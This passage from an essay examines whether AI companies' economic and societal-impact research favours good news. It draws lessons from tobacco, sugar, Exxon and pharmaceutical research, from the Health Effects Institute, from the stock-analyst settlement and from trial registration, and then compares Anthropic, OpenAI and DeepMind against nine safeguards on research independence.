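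But McCrory's essay counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted its economists to frighten legislators, because its figures are more likely to reassure them. One could argue that the company benefits from both messages, since Amodei's warnings impress investors and McCrory's figures calm everyone else, but that theory would fit any finding Anthropic published, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

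Former staff and anonymous sources have alleged that OpenAI prefers good news about jobs, which the company denies. Its framework can be read as reassuring, and Kollmeyer (2026) covered it for MarketWatch under a headline about OpenAI's top economist thinking the AI job apocalypse was overstated. But the framework's table also puts 42% of jobs in groups where AI could reduce employment, and another journalist could have led with that figure.

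OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, wrote in the foreword that "we cannot be complacent", and the report stresses that its categories are not forecasts. OpenAI's workforce plan from the previous autumn (OpenAI, 2025) said that some jobs would disappear and that the truth lay between predictions of mass job loss and predictions of a boom. This position is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants neither panic nor indifference.

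### What counts as an unfavourable finding?

To test whether companies favour good news, a researcher must first decide which findings are bad for them. This is harder for AI than for tobacco, because the same finding about AI can please one audience and upset another, whereas the finding that smoking causes cancer was clearly bad for cigarette companies.

| Finding | Business customers | Investors | Legislators worried about jobs |
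|---|---|---|---|
| AI lets firms hire fewer juniors | Mostly welcome | Mostly welcome | Unwelcome |
| AI has not raised unemployment | Little effect | Possibly disappointing | Welcome |
| AI slows experienced programmers down | Unwelcome | Unwelcome | Little effect |
| AI users learn less on the job | Unwelcome | Mostly unwelcome | Unwelcome |

Whether a finding counts as favourable can depend on which audience the critic has in mind. Suppose a company publishes 20 studies of jobs, of which 14 find small effects and six find large ones. A critic who thinks reassurance helps the company will call 70% of the studies favourable, while one who thinks alarm helps it will call the other 30% favourable. Neither percentage shows bias unless the critic knows what an unbiased set of studies would have found.

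Anyone counting unfavourable findings has to define them first. Before seeing any results, people outside the company could write down which answer to each question would reduce its sales, increase its legal risk or contradict what it has told governments. They would leave out questions on which these interests conflict. They could then compare the company's answers with those of independent studies that used similar data and measured the same thing.

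Most labour research would be excluded, including almost all the work on unemployment. Studies of whether the product works, whether people learn less when they use it and whether it harms them would remain. Anthropic's experiment on learning would count as unfavourable, and Microsoft's later trials found a much smaller benefit than its first. These examples are too few to show how often companies publish unfavourable results, but they are better evidence of candour than any forecast about jobs.

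## Tobacco, oil and drug companies' research on their own products

AI companies have published too few studies of their products' harms for anyone to work out how often they withhold unfavorable findings. Tobacco, oil, sugar and drug companies have studied their own products for much longer, and lawsuits and regulators have forced them to disclose many of their private files. Critics of AI companies often cite these industries as a warning, but some are much more like the AI industry than others.

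### The tobacco council

On 4 January 1954, a group of American tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Experiments on mice had recently suggested that smoking might cause cancer. *TIRC Announced*, a note in the industry's archives, says that the advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and aimed to reach 43 million Americans.

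The companies promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", according to the text reproduced by PBS. They set up a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run the research, with advice from a board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits much of the plan to John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, who convinced the companies' chief executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it.

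Lisa Bero, who has studied the industry's internal documents, writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the council's scientific board consisted of well-respected researchers, but that not all of the council's projects went through it. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which lawyers helped to select, design and publicise. A company lawyer wrote in a 1978 memo that some of these projects were meant to find scientists who could testify for the industry in court or before legislators.

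The industry used the same arrangement at a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three companies founded in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed most of its projects, and 70% of those dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved the rest, and almost two thirds of those dealt with second-hand smoke. Projects on second-hand smoke, which mattered most to the companies, were therefore more likely than others to avoid independent review.

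Much of the research the council paid for was probably sound. But when researchers surveyed its grantees in 1989, only about one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Most of the grantees believed that smoking caused serious disease. The companies could still point to the grants as proof that they were looking for an answer.

Tobacco companies kept some of their more relevant research abroad. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and its scientists found that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. The laboratory did not publish this finding. In 1986 a lawyer for another tobacco company, Brown & Williamson, advised that its affiliate British American Tobacco should stop producing information abroad that would help people who sued.

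The council closed under a 1998 settlement between the companies and 46 states. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* says that the companies may not re-create it. The settlement also closed the Center for Indoor Air Research, but two years later Philip Morris started a similar research programme. Three of the programme's six scientific advisers had previous ties to the centre.

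The US government also sued the companies for fraud. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), found that they had denied and distorted the dangers of smoking for decades. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reports that she singled out the lawyers, who she said had told scientists "what research they should and should not undertake". On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). It also held that a half-truth can be fraud if a company intends it to mislead, and that a pattern of internal research can help to prove that intent. A company that publishes only its reassuring studies could therefore be liable for fraud even if each study is true, although intent to defraud is difficult to prove.

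The tobacco council formally had a standing board of outside scientists to review its projects. No AI company is known to have given its impact researchers such a board. The council's board made little difference because lawyers could bypass it. When an AI company announces that it has outside advisers, it therefore matters how much of its research they see. For example, eighteen outside economists commented on Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, but they could not vouch for any studies they had not been shown.

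In other ways, the similarity is weak. There is no public evidence that lawyers at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind choose studies of jobs to help win lawsuits. The closest allegation is about Meta's lawyers and its research on social media and virtual reality, and Meta disputes it. The tobacco companies also worked together through a single council, whereas the AI companies run separate research units and compete with each other. If one of them hid a harm that its rivals' products didn't cause, the rivals would have good reason to expose it.

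### Reviews of passive smoking

Tobacco money also influenced what people read about research done outside the industry. Legislators rarely read original studies and rely instead on review articles, which summarise the evidence on a subject. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 such articles in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, and found that 39 of them (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

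| Authors | Reviews | Found no harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Not affiliated | 75 | 10 | 13% |

Barnes and Bero found that only the authors' affiliation predicted a review's conclusion once they accounted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication. They had expected the reviews that found no harm to be of poorer quality. The odds ratio for affiliation was 88, with a plausible range from 16 to 477. The range is wide because only two of the affiliated reviews found harm.

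Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94% against 13%), even though both groups were summarising the same body of research. The odds ratio of 88 is much larger because it compares odds rather than percentages. The odds were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, which gives a ratio of about 94 before adjustments.

The count can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, which would be industrial selection. Either way, the reviews would have misled a legislator who read them.

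Nobody seems to have done a similar count for reviews of AI's effects on work, where it would be harder to say which conclusions favour the companies.

Tobacco companies also tried to change the standard of evidence. In the 1990s Philip Morris lobbied European officials to disregard any study in which exposure less than doubled a risk. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, so the rule would have excluded it regardless of its quality. A similar rule for AI would exclude nearly all evidence about jobs, because even a severe recession rarely halves employment in an occupation.

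Bero accepts that some of the tobacco industry's objections to a US government report on passive smoking were valid, and that the report improved as a result. But the number of comments probably also delayed it. A critic's funding is a good reason to check an objection carefully, but not to ignore it.

### A paid review of sugar

The American sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco companies did. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954.

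The best-known example of the Sugar Research Foundation's influence is a 1967 review of diet and heart disease by Harvard scientists in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) cites letters showing that the foundation paid the scientists $6,500, worth about $50,000 in 2016, and saw drafts. In the review, the scientists blamed fat and cholesterol and played down sugar. They did not disclose the foundation's funding, though the journal did not then require them to.

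In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, the historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) dispute that this was a conspiracy. They argue that industry funding was normal at the time and that the Harvard scientists already held these views. If they are right, the foundation paid for an opinion that suited it but that the scientists sincerely held.

AI and social media companies also fund academics, who still don't always disclose it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, reports that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but that only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge funding from the company. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers. The paper also identifies individual academics who had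 worked with a company or taken its money without disclosing it.

### Exxon's climate projections

The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, employed scientists who forecast global warming well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, close to the actual rate.

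In public, ExxonMobil's executives emphasized uncertainty about climate change. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation. ExxonMobil has replied that people who accuse it of having known about climate change have reached the wrong conclusions. In 2019 a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors about the costs of climate regulation, but that case did not depend on whether its executives had misled the public about the science.

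Exxon's scientists published some of their climate projections in academic journals, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues oversimplify when they write that the company chose not to disclose its findings. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared different kinds of company documents. Among those that took a position, about 80% of the internal documents and peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people, while about 80% of the newspaper advertorials (advertisements written like opinion articles) expressed doubt.

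Exxon's case therefore shows that the public may not hear what a company's researchers find, even when they are free to publish. Far more people saw the advertorials than read climate journals. An AI company could likewise let its economists publish a worrying paper while its lobbyists told legislators that the evidence was too uncertain to act on. Anyone with access to both the research and the lobbyists' statements could check for this by comparing them, as Supran and Oreskes did with Exxon's statements.

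Anthropic's situation is currently the reverse of Exxon's, since Dario Amodei's warnings about unemployment are much more alarming than his chief economist's findings. The allegations about OpenAI's economic research, which the company denies, are closer to Exxon's case, but nobody has produced documents comparable to Exxon's.

Access to data also differs. Independent scientists could measure the temperature and model the climate without Exxon's help, so the company could cast doubt on global warming but not hide it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies to an imaginary oil industry with the only data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. The comparison fits research on how people use chatbots much better than research on employment.

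### How sound drug trials gave a distorted picture

Drug companies test their own products, and regulators check the results before a drug goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the plans and results of the trials that a company relies on for approval, including those that never appear in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used these records to compare the results the FDA had received with those doctors could read in journals, covering 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients.

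| FDA's reading of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials it reviewed (51%) to be positive.

This distortion could arise even if every trial was well run, because it came from how the results were reported. Of the 36 disappointing trials, 22 never reached a journal. Another 11 were presented as successes in papers that, for example, emphasised a favourable secondary measure instead of the one the trial had set out to test. A careful reader might have spotted the problem in some of those papers, but could not have corrected for the unpublished trials.

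When Turner's team combined all the trials of each drug, all 12 beat a placebo, but the published trials made the average benefit look about a third larger than the full set did. Doctors who prescribed the drugs may therefore have underestimated the case for trying something else. Turner's team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

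A larger review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2017), found a similar pattern when it combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

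The sponsored studies were no worse designed by the usual checks, and they were more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, a standard precaution against bias. Checking only for sloppy methods would therefore have missed the problem. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias came from how authors described their findings.

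Companies' choices about what to test probably explain some of these favourable results. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials. The drugs can't all be better than each other, but a company can choose doses, patients and measures that favour its own. The short exercise in GitHub's first trial of Copilot may have favoured Copilot in the same way.

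### How far the comparison goes

People who reject the comparison with tobacco often point out that AI companies warn the public about their own product. Cigarette companies insisted for decades that nobody had proved smoking dangerous, while Anthropic has told investors that its technology could threaten human survival. A company that wanted mainly to create doubt about AI's dangers would be unlikely to do this. But the warnings are mostly about future and industry-wide risks, so they do not show how the company would treat a finding that its chatbot was already harming users, which is closer to what the tobacco companies hid.

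Another objection is that AI's social harms are much less certain than those of smoking. An AI company that calls the evidence on jobs mixed may be right, since independent economists disagree too, so not every expression of doubt should be treated as a tactic. But the uncertainty is a weaker reason to dismiss the comparison, because the science of smoking was also unsettled when tobacco companies founded their council. Kessler found that scientists had not reached a consensus by 1953 and did so only around 1964.

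In 1954, a reader of the Frank Statement could not have known whether the tobacco companies would keep their promises. Some executives may have believed that research would clear cigarettes. The clearest sign of bad faith came later, when the companies hardly changed their public position despite overwhelming evidence that smoking was harmful. AI companies are still at a similarly early stage with AI's effects on jobs, and their present openness is only modest evidence of what they would do if independent research showed large job losses and governments proposed to restrict their products.

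Like drugs and unlike cigarettes, AI also has large benefits. The tobacco companies had no profitable way to make their main product safe, so honest research threatened the whole business. An AI company can often change a harmful feature and keep selling the model. Drug company research is therefore a better guide than tobacco company research to the bias readers should expect. Company research on AI is more likely to exaggerate a real benefit or omit some disappointing results than to conceal deadly harm for fifty years, as the tobacco companies did.

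AI companies do resemble the older industries in two ways, and in a third they have more power over the evidence. They face regulation that could depend on what researchers find. They fund some of the academics who might otherwise check their work. And they control more of the data than the tobacco companies did. Epidemiologists could ask people whether they smoked and then count the cancers, as Takeshi Hirayama did in an influential Japanese study of passive smoking in 1981. An outsider studying whether long chatbot conversations make lonely people lonelier can ask users how they feel, but can't easily read the conversations.

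The tobacco and Exxon cases are not a random sample, so they show what companies can do but not what they usually do. Historians know so much about tobacco because lawsuits released millions of documents, and Bero notes that outsiders don't have the same access to most industries. Companies that studied their products honestly and fixed the problems they found gave lawyers less reason to search their files. The drug reviews are better evidence of how companies usually behave, because they cover many studies that weren't chosen for being scandalous.

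Even so, nobody can apply the drug figures directly to AI. Turner's team could calculate the 51% only because the FDA had a record of all 74 trials. No regulator has a list of the studies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done on jobs or on their users' well-being, so an outsider who counted the published ones would not know how many were unpublished, just as a doctor who had read the 51 published drug trials would not know about the other 23.

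## Arrangements in other industries that protect research from its sponsor

Rules can protect researchers from the people who pay them, but the rules cost money and rarely remove all the bias. The best evidence comes from air pollution research, stock analysis and medical trials, where outsiders could repeat a disputed study or compare results before and after the rules changed.

### The Health Effects Institute

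In the late 1970s, US car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust fumes, had no source of research on the fumes' effects that both trusted. The agency's head and the companies' chief executives discussed the problem, and the Health Effects Institute opened in 1980, according to a presentation by the institute. The EPA has typically provided half of the institute's money and the vehicle industry the other half.

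The two sponsors agree on the members of the institute's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee invites proposals, picks the best and follows each study until the researchers hand in their final report. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the study, then writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the result. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* says that sponsors can comment on the institute's five-year research plan but have no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating studies. The institute also does not campaign for or against any policy.

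The institute's hardest test came after the EPA set new limits in 1997 on fine particles, which are specks of pollution less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. The agency relied partly on two studies. Harvard's Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults in 154 cities put the difference at 17%.

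Critics in industry and Congress questioned the methods. Some people demanded the data, while others objected that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it selected. The EPA says that it, Congress and industry also requested the project.

A panel of experts held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team audited a sample of the original records, found only a few errors and repeated the calculations. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) gives new estimates of 28% for the first study, up from 26%, and 18% for the second, up from 17%.

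Krewski's team then tried other statistical models, adding factors such as physical activity and marital status. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it weakened when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible. The sponsors did not review the report, and the institute printed comments from the original researchers alongside it.

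The result was unwelcome to the vehicle makers, who provided half of the institute's funding and could expect stricter exhaust limits, but it suited the EPA, which had based a regulation on the two studies. Joint funding probably helped because any clear answer would have disappointed one of the sponsors, so the institute could not please both by favoring either side. The case doesn't show what would happen if both sponsors wanted the same answer.

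In 2009 the institute published an extended analysis of the Cancer Society study, which again confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much higher than people had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

It also mattered that Harvard and the Cancer Society, rather than the vehicle makers, held the records and that both were willing to share them. An AI company that funded a similar institute would still control the usage data unless it also gave up the right to refuse access.

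Such an institute would be cheap for the AI industry. The Health Effects Institute (2025) reports spending $15.7 million in the year to June 2025, including only about $400,000 for reviewing finished studies. Anthropic took in $15.7 million roughly every four hours in the first half of 2026.

Delay is a bigger drawback. The reanalysis took two years and came out three years after the EPA had set its limits. An AI company could replace its main model several times in three years.

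Joint funding can also be insecure. The EPA's grants for the institute's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in one year. Contracts for energy research grew by more than the grants fell, but the institute still spent $2.5 million more than it received.

### Stock analysts at investment banks

Banks that employ stock analysts have a problem closer to the AI companies', because the researchers work for the business that gains or loses from their conclusions. The analysts advise investors on which shares to buy or sell. The same banks earn fees by helping companies issue shares or merge. A company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells people to sell its stock. During the boom that ended in 2000, analysts at one point made 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell".

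Regulators alleged that investment bankers had evaluated analysts' work, influenced their pay and helped decide which companies they covered. Ten banks settled in April 2003, and two more did so on similar terms in 2004. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, puts the penalties and other payments at more than $1.4 billion. The banks also had to accept new rules:

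- The research department could not report to investment banking, directly or indirectly. SEC's *Addendum A*, the part of the settlement that contains the rules, let the two heads share a boss only if that person had no direct responsibility for investment banking.
- Bankers could have no say in analysts' pay, and the bank could not base it on investment banking revenue.
- Investment banking revenue could not fund the research.
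- Bankers could not choose which companies analysts covered, and analysts could not help to win banking business.
- The two departments had to sit apart, and their staff could communicate only in specified circumstances.

Each bank had to hire an independent monitor to check its procedures.

By June 2003 there were only three "buy" recommendations for every "sell". The settlement explains little of this decline, because the ratio began falling in mid-2000, when share prices were dropping.

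A fairer test compares analysts who cover the same stock. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises research by Larocque and two colleagues that did this for 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each analyst's recommendation was from the median for that stock. If most analysts said "hold" and one whose bank was working for the company said "buy", that analyst counted as unusually optimistic.

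Before the settlement, analysts consistently favored their banks' clients. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks that had settled. It remained strong at other large banks, which had to follow industry-wide rules but had not paid a penalty. The remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while newly hired analysts showed none. By 2009, the remaining bias had disappeared.

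The comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the punishment, because the 12 banks that were fined also had the strictest rules. Larocque attributes the improvement to the worse consequences these banks could expect if they published biased research again. The results still suggest that rules against a conflict of interest may achieve little if nobody expects to be punished for breaking them.

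*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found more remaining bias, reporting that analysts had stopped favouring their banks' clients with optimistic ratings but were still reluctant to give them pessimistic ones. An AI company's economists might similarly stop exaggerating a product's benefits but still avoid publishing findings about its harms.

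Some of the bias may also have moved to practices the rules did not cover. After the settlement, many banks replaced their five ratings with three, and analysts often singled out favourite stocks as "top picks". Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 such picks. The companies picked were more likely to be clients of the bank than those with ordinary "buy" recommendations, though the picks were also better investments on average. The bad picks were the most likely to reflect the bank's interests, and professional investors could spot them but small investors could not.

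Serafeim and Wu (2017) found a conflict of interest that separating departments within a bank could not remove. They studied analysts who cover banks and might therefore want a job at one of them. These analysts' first forecasts of the year were more optimistic for banks that could become their employers, and their last forecasts were more pessimistic, which presumably gave those banks an easier target to beat. The pattern became stronger after the settlement. An economist at one AI company may likewise hope to work for another.

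The rules drove some star analysts out of investment banks. Their departure rate rose from 5.1% to 11.8%, while it did not change at other firms, according to the Rotman School of Management. *Regulations and Brain Drain*, the study behind those figures, found that the stars who left had given investors more useful information than the analysts who stayed to cover the same companies. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, top analysts' pay had fallen by 2008 to about a quarter of its 2000 peak. The end of the boom must have contributed to that.

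The research may also have become less useful. Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations as a whole had become less informative to investors, and the ten studies that GAO reviewed had mixed findings on whether forecasts had become more accurate. Reducing bias does not necessarily improve research, particularly if the best researchers leave.

The settlement no longer binds the banks, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, agreed on 5 December 2025 to end the remaining terms, and a court has since approved the change. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) cites a 2015 rule that covers the same conflicts throughout the industry. *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), by SEC commissioner Uyeda, calls the old requirements outdated and costly.

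Arthur Levitt, a former chair of the SEC, objected to the decision and was particularly worried about losing the requirement that a chaperone attend every conversation between bankers and analysts. *Time to Move On*, by FINRA president Cook, defends the decision. FINRA, an industry body, wrote the 2015 rule that still bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. That rule applies to more than 250 firms that the settlement never covered.

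Cook adds that the settlement had not stopped analysts at several of the banks from improperly helping to pitch for business. *2014-2015 Developments in Banking Law* (2015) describes one such case, over a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us, in which FINRA fined ten firms and found that six lacked procedures to prevent such help.

Larocque found that earlier industry-wide rules did little, which is a reason to worry about relying on such rules again. But that research ended in 2009, so it can't show how well the 2015 rule works.

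### Declaring a study before its results

Researchers with a secure budget and a good manager can still look through their data and report only the results that turned out best. Clinical trial registers exist partly to prevent this.

A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and several other outcomes. Since some of these may improve by chance, researchers who can pick the main outcome after seeing the results will conclude that quite a few useless drugs work.

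To register a trial, researchers enter its purpose, its design, who can take part and its main and secondary outcomes in a public database. Readers can then compare the entry with the published paper and notice if, for example, the entry gives deaths as the main outcome but the paper emphasises blood pressure. A 1997 US law created the register ClinicalTrials.gov, and many leading journals later refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. Researchers need publications for their careers, so this gave them a strong reason to register.

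*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

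Their best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to feature those results, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, not far from the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later ones weren't comparing drugs with tougher alternatives. Industry was still involved, with drug companies giving money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop.

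Another reason for caution is that funding for 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Some may have chosen a main outcome years earlier, for reasons unrelated to the register.

The study is also weak evidence of how often sponsors withhold whole trials from publication. Kaplan and Irvin chose large, publicly funded trials because nearly all of those get published. Registration also does not correct a biased design, such as an easy exercise that makes a coding assistant look more useful than it is.

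Registration costs little money, but it restricts researchers, who have to present an unexpected finding as a lead for another study instead of as their main result. They also get more disappointing results, some of which are very valuable to everyone else. One of the later trials, part of the Women's Health Initiative, found that a common hormone treatment did harm. Economists have estimated that the project returned about $140 for every dollar spent.

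### How the AI companies' units compare

These arrangements contain nine safeguards that an AI company could copy. In the table, "absent" means that the company is known to lack the safeguard, or that the safeguard works only if it is public and the company has not announced it. "Undisclosed" means that the company may have the safeguard without having announced it.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Anthropic Institute | OpenAI Economic Research | Google DeepMind's economists |
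|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research head's manager does not run sales or lobbying | Analysts | Undisclosed | Absent, as of December 2025 | Present |
| Pay does not depend on the product's success | Analysts, in part | Absent | Absent | Undisclosed |
| Executives cannot cut the budget over a result | Health Effects Institute | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Executives have no say in which studies go ahead | Health Effects Institute, analysts | Absent | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
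| Outside experts publish a review of every study | Health Effects Institute | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The unit must publish all its findings | Health Effects Institute | Absent | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| The unit does not argue for policies | Health Effects Institute | Absent | Undisclosed | Absent |
| A public register lists studies before their results | Medical trials | Absent | Absent | Absent |
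| Outsiders can punish a breach | Analysts, medical trials | Absent | Absent | Absent |

**Reporting lines.** Alex Imas passes this test at DeepMind because he reports to Shane Legg, a scientist, while OpenAI's Ronnie Chatterji reportedly answered to the head of global affairs. The analyst settlement was stricter, since it also barred research analysts from reporting indirectly to investment bankers. Under a similar rule, Jack Clark could share a boss with Anthropic's policy chief only if that boss had no direct responsibility for lobbying. Few AI chief executives could meet that condition, because they lobby governments themselves. A research head who answered to the board would avoid the problem.

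**Pay.** The settlement still let analysts' pay depend on the whole bank's profits, which GAO identified as a remaining conflict. The equivalent conflict is worse at Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank has many businesses, so an analyst's bonus depends only partly on investment banking, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, so the value of their shares depends largely on it. Google earns most of its money from other businesses, so Google shares would give Imas's team a weaker interest in AI's success, though the company has not said how it pays them.

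None of the AI companies has said who could cut its researchers' funding. The Health Effects Institute's main protection was a second sponsor with the opposite interest, and none of the companies is known to have one. A labour ministry might be a suitable second sponsor, provided its government was not also counting on AI for growth.

**Choice of studies.** Anthropic has to approve its Societal Impacts team's work. At DeepMind, Legg, who manages research head Imas, co-wrote the economics group's first large paper. Legg evidently has some influence, but this doesn't show whether Imas could go ahead with a study Legg opposed.

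The Health Effects Institute's reviewers assess every completed study and publish their assessments. Among AI companies, Anthropic came closest to this kind of outside review with the economists who commented on its scenarios.

**Publication.** Anthropic requires approval for publication, which is incompatible with a duty to publish everything. Former OpenAI researchers complained of tight limits on what they could publish, which suggests that OpenAI has no such duty either, but its current rules for economists are not public.

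Clark used the launch of Anthropic's scenarios to tell policymakers to prepare to spend, and a DeepMind paper recommended a negative income tax. Both are reasonable things for experts to say, but a unit known for supporting a policy may find it harder to publish evidence against that policy, or to convince opponents that it would.

**Registration.** A company may register a single experiment, but none of the three has announced a public list of all its impact studies. Such a list would probably be the easiest safeguard to add, because it would not require changing anyone's manager or pay.

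**Enforcement.** No outside body checks whether these companies keep their promises to their researchers. Anthropic could move its Institute into the policy department without breaking any known rule. If the banks are a good guide, this lack of enforcement is the most serious gap in the table, because bias stayed strong at banks that had rules but had never been penalized for breaking them. A company could partly fix this by hiring a monitor, as the 12 banks had to, and giving the monitor the right to publish its findings.

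University economists would also fail some of these tests. Few register studies of existing data, and no committee reviews everything they write. But their salaries seldom depend on an AI company's sales, and an AI company usually can't block their papers unless it supplied the data or the funding.

Only one of the 27 entries (nine safeguards for each of three units) is "present". Ten are "undisclosed", and the companies could resolve those by publishing their rules. The rest would require changes in practice, and the change to pay would probably be the hardest. If Anthropic stopped giving its economists shares, some of the best might move to teams that build models, much as star analysts left banks for investment funds. Anthropic could try to keep them by paying more in cash, which was harder for the banks once investment banking revenue could no longer fund research.

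## Can outside researchers check or replace the companies' own work?

University economists and other outsiders could check the companies' findings, or replace some of them with their own, if they had the same data as the companies' researchers. But each company decides who gets its usage data, and it often pays for outside research. How independent the results are depends on who picks the question, who holds the data and who can stop publication.

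### Anthropic's pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with three outside groups that wanted to run their own studies of how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data.

The groups picked the questions, and Anthropic did everything that involved users' conversations:

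1. Each group wrote a set of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped with the wording, and the company assessed the proposals for legal risk.
2. Anthropic tried out the questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, and the group revised them.
3. Anthropic ran the final questions through Clio on about 250,000 conversations per group, from April and May 2026.
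4. Anthropic's staff read every category that came out, and edited or removed some.
5. The group had about 60 days to analyse the rest and send Anthropic a first write-up.

The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the company's confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. They also gave the groups the right to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company has not announced any such right for its own researchers.

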